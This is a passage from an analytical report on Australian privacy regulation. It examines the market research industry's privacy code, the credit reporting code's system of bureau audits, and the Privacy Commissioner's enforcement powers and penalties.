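The right to deletion has nine exceptions. Most are unsurprising, such as those for frivolous requests or records that the law requires the researcher to keep. The last applies if the researcher is bound by contract to keep the information, so a client could apparently block a deletion request by requiring retention in its contract. It is not clear how often clients do this.

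The code covers only information about the people being researched. Members' marketing lists, client contacts and recruitment records fall under the APPs alone.

### What the association must do

ADIA is the code administrator. Its secretariat administers the code under the direction of its board, which also decides how to fund the work. The code sets no minimum budget or number of staff.

A Privacy Compliance Committee advises the secretariat. It must have an independent chair, at least two industry representatives and one consumer representative, and it must meet at least twice a year. The idea came from a February 2007 independent review of the first code. According to AMSRO's 2014 application, the reviewer wanted the committee to examine complaints. The Commissioner's office then clarified that it would keep deciding complaints itself, which left the committee to consider whether those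 complaints pointed to systemic failures.

The committee's 2014 terms of reference made all its business confidential. Members could not speak publicly as committee members without the written consent of AMSRO's president. A consumer representative who thought the association was ignoring a problem would have needed the president's permission to say so publicly in that role. The 2021 code reproduces only part of the terms of reference, so it is unclear whether this rule still applies.

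ADIA may set up a formal complaints process but does not have to. Companies should generally answer complaints within 30 days.

Much of what ADIA knows about compliance comes from its members. By 31 August each year, every member must report the number, nature and outcomes of complaints about breaches of the code. ADIA must then ask members about any problems they have had and publish an annual report that summarises the complaints.

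The code also says that ADIA will monitor compliance and investigate serious and repeated breaches, but it does not say how ADIA should monitor compliance. ADIA seems to do some checking. In Research Live's *ADIA to review privacy code*, its chief executive, Sarah Campbell, said the code relied significantly on privacy advice, "compliance checks and training", but she did not say how many checks ADIA makes or what they have found.

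Both ADIA and its members must report systemic problems to the Commissioner. Members must also report "serious and repeated" breaches, whereas ADIA must report "serious or repeated" ones. Taken literally, a member that commits a single serious breach does not have to report it under this rule. ADIA does have to report it, but may never find out about it. The drafters may not have intended this difference.

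A separate law narrows this gap by requiring companies to notify the Commissioner of data breaches likely to cause serious harm. When OAIC (2021) announced the current code, it stated that members must also tell the association about these notifications, although the code itself uses only the word "should".

ADIA's own duties are harder to enforce, as is usual for a code administrator, because the code defines a breach as a research company's failure to meet its obligations.

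### Two notices, then expulsion

Section 29 of the code sets out the disciplinary procedure:

1. The board forms the opinion that a member's conduct is "seriously improper" in relation to the code. It must then have the secretariat notify the member.
2. The member has seven business days to take all reasonable steps to put the conduct right and to tell the secretariat what it has done.
3. If those steps are inadequate, the board issues a final notice that gives the member another seven business days.
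4. The board may then take any action that the association's rules allow, including suspension or expulsion.

The code does not define "seriously improper conduct", which leaves the board a lot of discretion. The board must send the notices once it has formed its opinion, but it never has to impose a penalty. The Privacy Compliance Committee has no set role in the procedure. The code does not provide for an appeal or require ADIA to announce the result, though the association's other rules may.

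It is also unclear whether a member can avoid discipline by correcting its conduct in time. According to the OAIC statement, suspension and expulsion follow when a member ignores a final notice. But the code's wording lets the board act whenever it is satisfied that seriously improper conduct "has occurred". Following the code's wording would be better for the public, since ADIA could then punish a company that had sold survey answers for months and stopped only when the first notice arrived.

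Because the code binds only members, expulsion, the association's heaviest penalty, removes some protection from the people whose information the expelled company holds. The company, like any that leaves, is still liable for what it did before, but it no longer has to follow the rules that are stricter than the APPs. It could, for example, refuse deletion requests from people it interviewed while it was a member.

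In 2014 the Consumers Health Forum, which represents users of health care, was concerned that the code had no penalty harsher than suspension or expulsion. It suggested that the code at least mention the penalties under federal law. AMSRO added a sentence about statutory fines of up to A$1.7 million but did not change the disciplinary procedure. The sentence is not in the 2021 code.

Expulsion could still cost a company business. Since 2014 the association has had a Trust Mark, a seal for members that follow the privacy code and a professional code of behaviour and are certified to an international research standard. In CMO's *AMSRO's privacy code first to be recognised by privacy commissioner* (2014), a manager at the energy company AGL called the mark an easy way to show colleagues that a research supplier was reputable. ADIA's *Children's Online Privacy Code Consultation Submission on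 Issues Paper* (2025) claims that members serve most of Australia's 200 largest listed companies and almost all state and federal government organisations. If clients like these insisted on the mark, an expelled company could lose much of its revenue. But there is no public example of this, and a client might well keep a supplier it liked.

Companies with the Trust Mark also have independent audits every year, according to AdNews' *ADIA launches independent review of privacy code* (2026). However, the auditors may not test compliance with the privacy code. An earlier reviewer recommended adding an explicit privacy component to the industry's quality audits. Both the 2014 terms of reference and the 2021 code list that recommendation as a matter for the committee to advise on, and neither says the industry has carried it out.

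### The compliance record

Membership has been fairly stable. AMSRO claimed more than 100 members in April 2014, while Daily Research News Online's *Privacy First for Australian MR Association* (2014) reported 90 that December. ADIA had close to 90 in July 2025. The code has avoided the low uptake of the biometrics code, which hardly anyone signed.

Much less is known about what those members have done. Under section 28, ADIA should by now have published several annual reports with summaries of complaints, but none seems to be readily available online. ADIA's 2025 submission describes the code and the committee's work but gives no figures for complaints or breaches. The OAIC's 2020 statement says AMSRO published the report of the review that led to the current code, but that report is just as hard to find.

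These gaps make it impossible to say how many complaints members have received, how many breaches ADIA has reported to the Commissioner, or whether the board has ever sent a notice under section 29. There seems to be no public account of a suspension or expulsion, but this is weak evidence that none has occurred, because the code does not require ADIA to announce one. ADIA may also have sent the Commissioner annual reports that are hard for the public to find.

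The association has instead made a broad claim about its record. In April 2014 its president, Nicola Hepenstall, said it had gone ten years "without a privacy breach". By December, in the CMO report, the claim had become ten years "without a finding of a privacy breach". The second version is much more careful, because the Commissioner would know whether his office had ever ruled against one of the around 90 companies, but nobody could know that they had never mishandled an interview record.

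The December claim is probably true. Timothy Pilgrim, then the Commissioner, welcomed the new code in the same news report, and he would have had reason to object if his office had found a breach. Terry Aulich, who chaired the committee, made the same claim later in B&T's *AMSRO applauds ACCC's preliminary report safeguard data privacy*, saying that no member had ever "been found to be in breach" after 15 years under the code.

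But the absence of a finding is weak evidence that members complied. As with the insurers, people can complain only about misuse they notice, and a settled complaint produces no finding. A person who has finished a telephone interview cannot see whether the company stored their name separately from their answers or deleted it when the project ended.

OAIC's *Privacy concerns and dispute resolutions* reports that relatively few Australians take action when privacy problems arise, often because they expect a poor outcome or find the process complex. Many survey respondents have probably also never heard of the code. In 2014 the Consumers Health Forum asked AMSRO to require researchers, when collecting people's data, to give them the code, the company's privacy policy and information about their right to complain. AMSRO's committee declined because it considered the existing notices sufficient.

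The claim is even weaker evidence that the association itself disciplined its members. AMSRO described the Commissioner as the code's adjudicator, so a "finding" probably means a decision by the Commissioner. An association that had never checked its members could have made the same claim. So many companies are unlikely to have handled personal information for ten years without a single breach, and a careful monitor would probably have found some.

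Members may still comply well. Researchers usually have little use for a respondent's identity once a study is over, so they have less reason than many companies to misuse personal information. Aulich later told AdNews that members complied with the code "at a very high rate". That is more believable than a perfect record, but Aulich gave no figure.

### Reviews of the code

The code requires an independent review at least every five years. ADIA's board appoints the reviewer, and ADIA pays for the review. ADIA also writes the terms of reference in consultation with the Privacy Compliance Committee. The reviewer must seek the views of the Commissioner, government agencies, industry, consumer representatives and the general public. ADIA must publish the reviewer's report with its response.

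For the review that produced the current code, AMSRO published a draft on 11 December 2019 and accepted comments until 17 January 2020. This period was longer than the legal minimum but ran across Christmas and the Australian summer holidays. The reviewer then made recommendations, and AMSRO revised the draft again after comments from the OAIC. The new version took effect in March 2021, more than a year after the consultation closed.

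The main changes required members to tell AMSRO about data breaches, including any that exposed a weakness other researchers might share, and required AMSRO to ask members for feedback each year. Peter Leonard, the data and technology lawyer who reviewed the code, praised the result in Research Live's *Australian information commissioner approves AMSRO privacy code*. He said regulators now looked at the processes companies put in place as well as their promises, and that the code reflected this through active oversight, transparency about compliance and consequences for breaches. The code provides for all three, but outsiders need the annual reports to judge whether they work.

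The regulator's explanations for registering the code also inspire little confidence. OAIC's *Explanatory Statement Privacy (Market and Social Research) Code 2014* (2014) describes a 32-day consultation that drew submissions from two AMSRO members, but AMSRO's application shows about six weeks and a submission from an outside critic, the Consumers Health Forum. The statement for the current code contains a passage about the efficiency of the family courts, presumably copied from another document. These mistakes suggest that nobody checked the published reasons very carefully, but they do not show that officials neglected the code itself. The OAIC did ask for changes to the 2020 draft.

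ADIA announced the latest review in May 2026, on schedule. According to AdNews, it covers the use of AI, the privacy of children and young people, overseas data sharing and enforcement. Research Live also lists the responsibilities of members' privacy officers.

The 2021 code has no specific rules on AI or children. For children, members rely on a professional code of behaviour. According to ADIA's 2025 submission, researchers generally consider it acceptable to interview people aged 14 to 17, with a parent's permission if the topic is sensitive. For younger children, they would usually interview a parent or another responsible adult. If ADIA moved these rules into the privacy code, breaching them would be against the law.

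A public consultation followed, closing on 13 August. Research Live's *ADIA launches public consultation on privacy code* reported that the reviewer, former Tasmanian senator Aulich, had already finished examining the code, and that the proposed changes included more responsibilities for members' privacy officers. Aulich said the code had "held up well" but needed amending because technology and the law had changed.

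Aulich and Leonard have each held both of the main outside roles under the code:

| Period | Chair of the Privacy Compliance Committee | Independent reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Terry Aulich | No five-yearly review; Nigel Waters redrafted the code with the board and committee |
| 2019–2020 | Terry Aulich, apparently | Peter Leonard |
| 2026 | Peter Leonard | Terry Aulich |

Leonard took over from Aulich after AMSRO had become ADIA. AdNews' *ADIA appoints Peter Leonard as chair of Privacy Compliance Committee* described Aulich as the long-time chair and said he would stay on as a privacy consultant to ADIA. It is unclear whether he was still a consultant when he began the 2026 review. The code requires the review to be independent but does not define "independent" or bar a former chair or a consultant from conducting it.

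The same article lists the committee's other members as one consumer representative, one industry representative, one legal representative and Campbell, ADIA's chief executive. The code requires at least two industry representatives, so the committee complied only if Campbell or the legal representative counted as one. The consumer representative, David Vaile, also held that seat in 2014.

Waters also served on the committee from 2007 to 2013, before he redrafted the code. The same names may recur simply because few people in Australia are likely to know both privacy law and survey research well. But the 2026 reviewer assessed arrangements he had helped to run, including the committee he used to chair.

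The Codes Register still lists the 2021 version, and ADIA does not appear to have announced the outcome of the review. ADIA may have to revise the code again because the Privacy Act, on which it is based, may change soon. The Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Reform* consultation paper sets out roughly 40 proposals, some of them in a draft bill to amend the Act.

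## Enforcement by contract and audit: the credit reporting code

A market research company can keep interviewing people after its trade association expels it. A lender that lost access to credit reports would find it harder to operate, because most mainstream lenders check an applicant's credit history before approving a loan. The CR code uses this dependence to enforce privacy law. The companies that hold the credit histories must check whether lenders comply, and they can cut off access for lenders that do not.

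Lenders send credit bureaus information about their customers' accounts, repayments and defaults. When someone applies for a loan, the lender pays a bureau for a report on that person's dealings with other lenders. Phone companies and energy retailers can count as lenders too. In the Attorney-General's Department's *Review of Australia's Credit Reporting Framework* (2024), independent reviewer Heidi Richards estimated that lenders make around 15 million of these enquiries a year. Equifax was by far the largest of the three main bureaus at the time. The other two were illion and Experian, and Experian had announced that it would buy illion.

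### A compulsory code with an industry author

A lender cannot avoid the CR code by staying out of the trade association. The code exempts only "non-participating" lenders, broadly those that take no part in credit reporting. Under the Privacy Commissioner's *Privacy (Credit Reporting) Code 2025* (2025), a lender that has told customers it may send their information to a bureau counts as participating. It becomes exempt only if it has never sent any such information and tells those customers in writing that it will not.

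The CR code also explains a different part of the Privacy Act than an APP code does. The credit reporting rules in Part IIIA replace the APPs for this kind of information. They set out what bureaus may collect, who may see it and how long bureaus may keep it.

The Australian Retail Credit Association (Arca), whose members include both lenders and bureaus, drafts the code. The OAIC appointed it to do so in 2012, and the first version took effect in March 2014.

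The current version of the code dates from 25 March 2025 and came from the Commissioner, not from Arca. According to the OAIC's *Explanatory Statement — Privacy (Credit Reporting) Code 2025* (2025), the only change in this version lets the Commissioner postpone the code's four-yearly independent review by up to two years. The OAIC records that the previous review began on 26 March 2021, so the change took effect one day before the next review was due and gave the Commissioner until March 2027 to begin it.

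Changes to the code have taken from a few days to several years. The OAIC's register shows that Arca applied on 31 March 2014 to lengthen a grace period from 5 to 14 days, and the new version was in force on 3 April. The much more substantial proposals from the 2021 review took effect in October 2024, three and a half years after that review began. Both Arca and the OAIC consulted on these proposals, and some stakeholders told Richards that this double consultation was a problem.

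Consumer groups told Richards that they worked well with Arca but thought it wrong in principle for an industry body to write its own binding rules. Three of the four major banks and two of the bureaus had seats on Arca's board, according to the Attorney-General's Department, and consumer representatives had none. Arca's rules need the Commissioner's approval, but the Commissioner lacks strong powers to make Arca amend an application.

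### From statute to contract to audit

The Act and the code together create a chain of enforcement:

1. Each bureau must sign contracts that require lenders to keep the information they supply accurate, up to date and complete, and to protect the information they receive. The contracts must also oblige both sides to follow Part IIIA, the regulations and the code. A lender that breaks these privacy rules therefore also breaks its contract.
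2. The bureau must assess which lenders are most likely to break the rules, using evidence such as complaints and requests for corrections.
3. It must have lenders audited, concentrating on the riskiest. A lender has to give the auditor reasonable access to its records and take reasonable steps to fix any problems.
4. If a lender fails to meet its obligations, the bureau must take whatever action is reasonable. It can end the contract, but first it must give the lender notice and a chance to dispute the decision.
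5. By 31 August each year, the bureau must give the Commissioner a list of the lenders it audited. It must also publish the number of audits, any significant findings and the response to them, without naming the lenders. A separate annual report covers corrections and complaints.

The Commissioner can also ask for any auditor's full report, which gives the regulator more to work with than the market research code does.

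The Privacy Commissioner's text allows several kinds of auditor: the bureau's own compliance staff, consultants hired by the bureau or the lender, or an organisation funded by the industry. Auditors must have had no significant financial interest in the lender, and no job or directorship there, for the past 12 months. If they work for the bureau, its structure must give them "functional independence". They must also have no other association that would make them look less independent. That last rule cannot exclude bureau staff merely because their employer sells reports to the lender, since the code expressly allows them to do audits.

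Every three years, each bureau must commission an independent review of its compliance, consult the Commissioner on the choice of reviewer and the scope, and publish the result. Each bureau must also belong to an external dispute resolution scheme. According to the Attorney-General's Department, lenders must belong to one too, but the code also makes arrangements for lenders that do not. Their customers can complain to the Commissioner.

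### What the audits found

Equifax, the largest bureau, usually starts an audit by asking a lender detailed questions about its own compliance, according to the *2024-25 Credit Provider Audit Program* (2025). Its compliance staff review the answers and may end the audit there if the answers are satisfactory and suggest low risk. If the answers are poor or the lender does not reply, Equifax may require the lender to hire an independent auditor at the lender's expense.

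Equifax began ten audits in 2024. Eight found no issues, one was late and continued into 2025, and one ended with a "change of access", which Equifax does not explain. There were no significant findings. Equifax began another 13 audits in 2025. When it published its report that August, 12 were awaiting a response and the other had found no issues.

These results are hard to interpret because Equifax does not state how many of the audits went beyond the questionnaire. A lender that does not know its records are wrong will probably not report the problem in its answers. Equifax ranks lenders by risk and audits the riskiest first, so a clean result for this group would be reassuring if the audits were thorough.

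Customers' complaints have revealed larger problems. AFCA, the financial ombudsman, told Richards that it had identified 16 systemic problems in credit reporting over three years, affecting 270,000 consumers. Some lenders had failed to report that accounts were closed, for example, and others had made mistakes in listing defaults. Equifax's audits are meant to find errors of this kind, but AFCA's figures do not prove that the audits missed any, because the figures cover the whole industry and a somewhat earlier period.

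The audits also cover few lenders each year. In June 2024, 115 companies had signed the industry's data-sharing rules. If most of them deal with Equifax, ten audits a year would cover fewer than one in ten. Concentrating on the riskiest lenders is sensible, but it makes the quality of each audit more important.

Independent reviewers also assess the bureaus themselves. The accounting firm BDO reviewed Equifax (*Independent Review of Compliance with Part IIIA Privacy Act 1988*, 2021), and the law firm Piper Alderman gave an opinion on Experian's compliance. Richards found that such reports consisted largely of policy reviews and gave little assurance that the audits of lenders were effective. Bureaus do not have to publish those audits in full, and there is no public follow-up.

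In its 2021 review of the code, the OAIC also raised concerns about a shortage of resources at the regulator. Richards cites the review on the conflict of interest in making bureaus police their own customers. Richards also had trouble getting publishable data because bureaus considered some figures commercially sensitive and supplied them in confidence.

### Complaints and corrections

AFCA received about 7,600 credit reporting complaints in 2023–24, about 7% of its total. The insurance code's adjudicator received five complaints in roughly three years. People are much more likely to notice a mistake in a credit report, since it may come up when a lender turns them down.

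The number of complaints overstates how often lenders break the rules. AFCA does not pursue many of them, sometimes because they are invalid or outside its remit. More than a fifth come through credit repair firms and debt management services, which charge people to challenge entries, including accurate ones, on their credit reports. The total is also small compared with the roughly 20 million people on whom a large bureau holds files.

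Delays in correcting reports are stronger evidence of poor compliance. The Privacy Act gives bureaus and lenders 30 days to deal with a correction request, unless the customer agrees to wait longer. The Attorney-General's Department reports that Experian took an average of about 35 days in 2023. Equifax also averaged 35 days in 2021 but had cut this to 21 by 2023. Some customers may have agreed to extensions, but an average above the limit suggests that late corrections were common. A home buyer could lose a purchase while waiting for a correction.

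At Equifax, 0.34% of people on file asked for a correction in 2022–23, and 32% of those requests succeeded. The code deserves some credit for making these figures public. People outside the industry can't calculate the same rates for market researchers.

Richards concluded that the framework was structurally sound and found too little evidence to say that it was causing widespread harm to consumers. Richards also knew of no major data breach at an Australian credit bureau. The weak point was oversight, and Richards suggested that continuing complaints about data quality and corrections might result from this.

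Martin (2026) reported in *New rules aim to ease credit report corrections for fraud and hardship* that Arca had since issued guidance to make lenders' decisions on corrections more consistent. Guidance may help lenders that are unsure of the rules, but it does not give anyone a new way to penalise slow lenders.

### The industry's rules on sharing data

The industry has a second set of rules, the Principles of Reciprocity and Data Exchange (PRDE), a voluntary agreement among lenders and bureaus. An Arca subsidiary, the Reciprocity and Data Exchange Administrator, runs it. The signatories accounted for more than 96% of regulated credit accounts in 2024.

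The ACCC, Australia's competition regulator, divides the main provisions into three groups:

- **Reciprocity:** a lender can receive information only up to the level of detail at which it supplies information. If it shares credit limits and the dates when accounts opened and closed, but not repayment histories, it cannot see other lenders' repayment histories.
- **Consistency:** a lender must supply the same information to every bureau with which it has a services agreement.
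- **Enforceability:** there are procedures and sanctions for signatories that do not comply.

Reciprocity is a kind of sanction because a lender that contributes less data gets less back, whether or not anyone brings a case against it. The agreement also restricts what signatories can share with companies that have not signed.

The industry needed the ACCC's authorisation because competitors were agreeing to limit one another's access to data, which could expose them to legal action under competition law. The ACCC accepted that the rules dealt with a "free rider" problem, in which some lenders would use everyone else's data without contributing their own. It first authorised the rules in 2015, for five years.

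The ACCC issued a decision on the renewal in November 2020, then discovered that an IT fault had hidden a submission by the Australian Privacy Foundation. It consulted again and made a new decision in December, authorising the rules until 31 December 2026.

That date is less than four weeks away, and it is unclear whether the ACCC has agreed to another extension. Arca has argued to the regulator that fuller data sharing has raised loan approval rates and increased competition (Martin, 2026, *Comprehensive credit reporting lifts approval rates, Arca submission finds*).

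Some companies told Richards that the rules were rigid and expensive to follow, which had led some smaller lenders to stay out of the system. But small lenders that do take part can see repayment histories that only the big banks used to hold, and one said this had been fundamental to its ability to compete. The rules probably help small lenders that can afford to join and hurt those that cannot.

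### How strong is the threat of losing access?

The threat is strong today because the shared data covers most of the market. By 2023 it included about 92% of home loans and nearly all credit card accounts. But the industry did not get there through reciprocity alone, as Arca's figures on detailed data sharing show:

| Year | Lenders taking part | Accounts covered (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 4 | 0.1 |
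| 2018 | 19 | 11.7 |
| 2019 | 34 | 21.5 |
| 2021 | 62 | 23.0 |
| 2023 | 85 | 23.1 |

Two years after the ACCC first authorised the rules, only four lenders were sharing this information. In late 2017 the government announced that it would force the major banks to take part, and they began supplying data in 2018. Parliament passed the law in 2021. It requires large banks to supply data to the bureaus that, on a set date, already had privacy contracts with them of the kind described above (Federal Register of Legislation, 2021). Being shut out of the shared data would not have worried many lenders in 2017, because there was so little of it. The major banks' data made access valuable, and the banks might not have supplied it without the threat of legislation.

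Reciprocity also works best against lenders that withhold data. It does much less about a lender that supplies plenty of data but makes errors in it, or one that takes two months to correct a mistake. For those failures, a bureau has to audit the lender, decide that it has broken its contract and choose a penalty.

The bureau has a commercial reason not to enforce the code strictly, because lenders are its customers. If it ended a major bank's contract, it would lose the fees from that bank's enquiries and possibly some of the bank's data, which would make its reports less useful to every other lender. The bank's customers could also suffer if their good repayment records stopped appearing in those reports. A bureau could therefore credibly threaten to end a small lender's contract, but could hardly do the same with one of the four major banks.

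Equifax should be the bureau best able to be strict with lenders. Estimates given to Richards put its market share at 70% to 90%, depending on the type of lending, so a lender that left in protest would lose the fullest set of data available. Smaller bureaus have more reason to fear losing customers. Yet Equifax's recent audits produced no significant findings, and the unexplained "change of access" is the only hint in its report that a lender may have lost data as a result.

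Equifax does not seem to want to oversee lenders, and told Richards that the regulator should be accountable for doing so. Its position could be self-interested, since audits cost money and may annoy customers, but consumer groups also wanted to end the arrangement. The Attorney-General's Department reports that industry participants themselves considered the current compliance system ineffective.

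The regulator has not made up for weak audits either. Richards knew of only one case in which the OAIC had taken regulatory action over credit reporting, a 2016 decision involving Veda, the bureau that became Equifax. The OAIC has general powers to investigate but no specific power to monitor credit reporting routinely. A bureau that is lenient with a lender therefore runs little risk of detection.

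Richards recommended that Parliament abolish the contractual audits and let the regulator require regular audits instead. Richards also recommended that the industry fund an independent committee to monitor lenders and bureaus and impose sanctions for serious breaches, as happens under the banking industry's code.

The review also recommended removing the CR code's legal force and moving its essential rules into statute or regulations. Arca or another industry body would then write a code of conduct for consumers to read, and the regulator would approve it. Industry would keep a role in setting standards and monitoring compliance, but it would no longer draft the legally binding rules.

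Arca welcomed the call to modernise the system but had concerns about some recommendations, according to MPA's *Arca urges swift action on credit reporting reforms*. The 2025 code still makes the bureaus responsible for auditing lenders. In October 2026, Tchetchenian reported in *Credit fears fuel push to overhaul reporting rules* that an alliance of industry and consumer groups was calling for major changes to the system.

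## What the regulator can do when a code fails

A company that breaks a registered privacy code has broken the law, whether or not its trade association or credit bureau acts. The Commissioner can order the company to remedy the breach, or ask a court for a penalty that can now exceed A$50 million. Yet there seems to be no published case of the Commissioner using these powers against a company for breaching an industry-written APP code.

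### From a breach to a penalty

Under sections 13 and 26A of the *Privacy Act 1988*, a breach of an APP code is an interference with privacy, so the Commissioner handles it like a breach of the APPs. The Commissioner can investigate in response to a complaint or on their own initiative, and can demand documents and question witnesses.

If conciliation fails, the Commissioner can make a determination, a formal decision that the company interfered with someone's privacy. A determination can require the company to stop the conduct, hire an independent adviser to review its practices, or pay compensation, but it cannot impose a fine. If the company ignores it, the Commissioner or the complainant must go to a federal court, which considers from scratch whether the breach happened. The insurance adjudicator's decisions had the same weakness.

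A company can also offer an undertaking, a written promise that a court can enforce. In March 2020 the Commissioner sued Meta, which owns Facebook, over the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. In December 2024 Meta gave an undertaking to fund a A$50 million payment scheme for affected Australians.

To punish a company, the Commissioner usually has to ask a court for a civil penalty. Parliament raised the maximum penalty in December 2022 and added two lower tiers of penalties in December 2024.

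| Type of breach | Maximum penalty for a company |
|---|---|
| Serious interference with privacy | The greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit the company gained or, if the court cannot work out the benefit, 30% of its adjusted turnover over the period of the breach |
| Any other interference with privacy | A$3.3 million |
| Specific breaches listed in the Act, such as leaving required content out of a privacy policy | A$330,000 in court, or an infringement notice of up to A$66,000 |

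The two lower tiers are multiples of a "penalty unit", which was worth A$330 in December 2024. The government indexes the unit to inflation, so the current maximums may be somewhat higher.

The middle tier probably matters most for codes, because many of the duties codes add are modest. Market researchers, for example, must tell people where their details came from. A single failure would rarely be serious, so before December 2024 it would normally have carried no penalty.

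The lowest tier is less useful because it covers certain breaches of the APPs and of the rules on reporting data breaches, but not duties that exist only in an industry code. The Commissioner can send a market research company an infringement notice for a defective privacy policy, but would have to go to court to penalise it for breaking the code's stricter rule on direct marketing.

### The enforcement pyramid

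The new tiers bring the Privacy Act closer to a model that Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They argued that a regulator should start with persuasion and move to harsher measures only if a company refuses to cooperate. They drew the options as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base because most cases should end there. The levels above it were warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the company's licence and, at the top, loss of the licence. The regulator moves back down the pyramid when the company starts to cooperate.

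In this model, persuasion works because the company expects something worse if it refuses. The regulator therefore needs a range of sanctions. A regulator whose only sanction is drastic will seldom be willing to use it, and companies will realise this.

Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own rules, and the government approves them and punishes breaches. Australia's privacy codes are similar, except that an association writes one set of rules for all its members.

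For most of the codes' history, the Privacy Act had little of this pyramid. Courts had no general power to impose civil penalties for breaches of privacy until March 2014. For the next ten years, the Commissioner had very few options between a determination, which carries no fine, and a court case over a serious or repeated breach. The top of the pyramid is still missing because companies don't need a licence to handle personal information, so the Commissioner has none to revoke. The Commissioner can, however, ask a court to stop a particular practice.

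### The Commissioner's record

In October 2025, the Federal Court imposed the first civil penalty under the Act, ordering Australian Clinical Labs to pay A$5.8 million. Hackers had stolen the data of about 223,000 people from a pathology business the company owned. Of the penalty, A$4.2 million was for poor security, and the rest was for failing to assess the breach properly and report it promptly. The company and the Commissioner had agreed on the amount before asking the court to approve it.

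The conduct occurred in 2022, before the higher penalties took effect, so the old maximum of A$2.22 million per breach applied. The court counted a separate breach for each person, which put the theoretical maximum at about A$495 billion and suggests that statutory maximums are a poor guide to what a company will pay.

The case took three years and eight months from the hack to the penalty, and others have taken longer. In June 2026 the Commissioner found that the phone company Optus had breached customers' privacy by listing their details in the White Pages directory. *Optus found to have violated individuals' privacy in White Pages listing* (So, 2026) dates the start of the investigation to 2021. The breach affected 51,000 customers, according to iTnews' *Marathon OAIC investigation finds Optus breached 51,000 customers' privacy*.

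Smaller sanctions should be quicker, but the Commissioner took almost two years to issue the first notices under the powers created in December 2024. Crotty (2026) reported in *Privacy crackdown puts handling of tenant data under scrutiny* that the notices followed a sweep of 60 organisations that began in January 2026. The OAIC chose the organisations partly by size and location and focused particularly on those at high risk, including some with previous data breaches. Neely adds that the sweep covered sectors that collect information in person, such as pharmacies and car rental, and that the Commissioner found a significant proportion of the organisations did not comply.

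The sweep shows that the OAIC can check a whole group of companies without waiting for complaints. ADIA has only about 90 members, so a similar check of every company under the market research code would be about 50% larger. But it would find only problems that are visible in a privacy policy. Officials would have to inspect researchers' records to find out whether they delete names when a project ends.

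The OAIC has plenty of other work, so an official deciding what to investigate next would need a good reason to choose a market research association with no known scandal. The OAIC received more than 3,000 privacy complaints in both 2022–23 and 2023–24, and it also oversees freedom of information. When it published its latest annual report in October 2026, the OAIC (2026) described growing demand. Three days later it announced that reports of data breaches, including large-scale ones, were still rising.

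This may be one reason for the lack of public action under the market research code. Another is that the code mostly restates the APPs, so the Commissioner could treat a typical failure, such as poor data security, as a breach of the APPs without mentioning the code. Members may also have complied well. The CR code, the only other industry-written code on the register, has only a slightly longer enforcement record. Richards knew of just one regulatory action over credit reporting.

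A company that loses a large amount of customer data now has good reason to expect the Commissioner to escalate, but a company that quietly ignores an extra duty in a code has much less reason to. Ayres and Braithwaite's model also works best when a regulator deals with the same companies repeatedly, and a market research company may never have dealt with the Commissioner.

### Changing, removing or writing a code

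The Commissioner can also vary a code, as happened with the CR code's review dates in 2025, or remove it from the register. Removal is a weak threat against an industry that delays, because companies have fewer obligations without the code. A stronger threat is that the Commissioner can write a stricter code if an industry body refuses a request to develop a code or produces an inadequate draft. Since December 2024, the responsible minister has also been able to direct the Commissioner to write an APP code, including an urgent temporary one lasting up to 12 months.

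No code on the register was written because an industry failed to write its own. The Commissioner did write the code for government agencies, and Parliament has now required one for children.

The Children's Online Privacy Code must be registered by 10 December 2026. As of 5 December, the OAIC had not announced its registration. According to the OAIC's summary, the code will cover social media, messaging and many other online services that children are likely to use or that primarily concern children's activities. Health services are exempt. In the draft, the services primarily concerned with children's activities included school management systems and internet-connected baby monitors (Read, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *OAIC's Children's Online Privacy Code*).

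Mallesons' *OAIC consults on new Children's Online Privacy Code* (2026) lists the main duties in the draft:

- Services must take reasonable steps to find out a user's age before collecting personal information.
- By default, they may collect only what is "strictly necessary" from a child.
- They need consent, limited in time, to use a child's information for another purpose. For children under 15, a parent must give it.
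- Children can ask a service to destroy their information.

The Children's Online Privacy Code will have the same legal effect as a code developed by industry, according to the law firm Russell Kennedy. But it is direct regulation in the form of a code, because the regulator drafted it instead of a trade association. The regulator is the code developer, and it consulted children and parents as well as companies (OAIC, *Children's Online Privacy Code*).

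Even if the code is registered on time, its duties may start later, which would delay protection. Ashurst's *The kids are online* (2026) noted during the consultation that the start date was still unknown.

### Two larger schemes

Australia has too few privacy codes to show much about how a regulator responds when industry rules fail. It has used codes far more in telecommunications, which ACMA regulates, and in online safety, which the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety) regulates. The three schemes treat a breach differently.

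| Scheme | When a company breaks an industry-written code | When industry's rules are inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The breach is itself unlawful | The Commissioner can write a code |
| Telecommunications, before the 2025 law | ACMA could warn the company or direct it to comply. A penalty was possible only if the company then broke the direction | ACMA can write a binding standard |
| Telecommunications, under the 2025 law | ACMA can seek a penalty for the breach itself | ACMA can write a binding standard |
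| Online safety | eSafety can direct the company to comply. A penalty is possible if the company breaks the direction | eSafety can write a binding standard, and can seek a penalty for a breach without first giving a direction |

#### Telecommunications

Phone and internet companies have written codes under the *Telecommunications Act 1997* for nearly three decades. The best known, the Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code, covers matters such as sales, billing and credit. ACMA registers the codes, but for most of that time it could not seek a penalty for a first breach. A company that misled customers in breach of the code could expect a direction to comply, and risked a penalty only if it broke the rules again.

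Even then, the maximum penalty for breaching a direction was A$250,000, which a large phone company could easily afford. The *Telecommunications Amendment (Enhancing Consumer Safeguards) Act 2025* removed the need to issue a direction first and raised the maximum to about A$10 million. Parliament gave telecommunications codes the direct legal force that privacy codes already had, while still allowing industry to write the rules.

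On some subjects, though, the government had already stopped relying on industry to write the rules. In 2023 the communications minister directed ACMA to write a standard on customers in financial hardship, because the industry code did not protect them well enough. The standard took effect in March 2024.

This fits what the department responsible for communications found in a 2020 report, quoted in *Does digital co-regulation function in children's best interests?* The department found code-making better suited to technical matters, on which companies need to cooperate, than to consumer protections that cost them money. For example, two phone networks both gain from agreeing on how to transfer a customer's number, but neither gains much from a rule that makes it wait longer before disconnecting someone who cannot pay.

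#### Online safety

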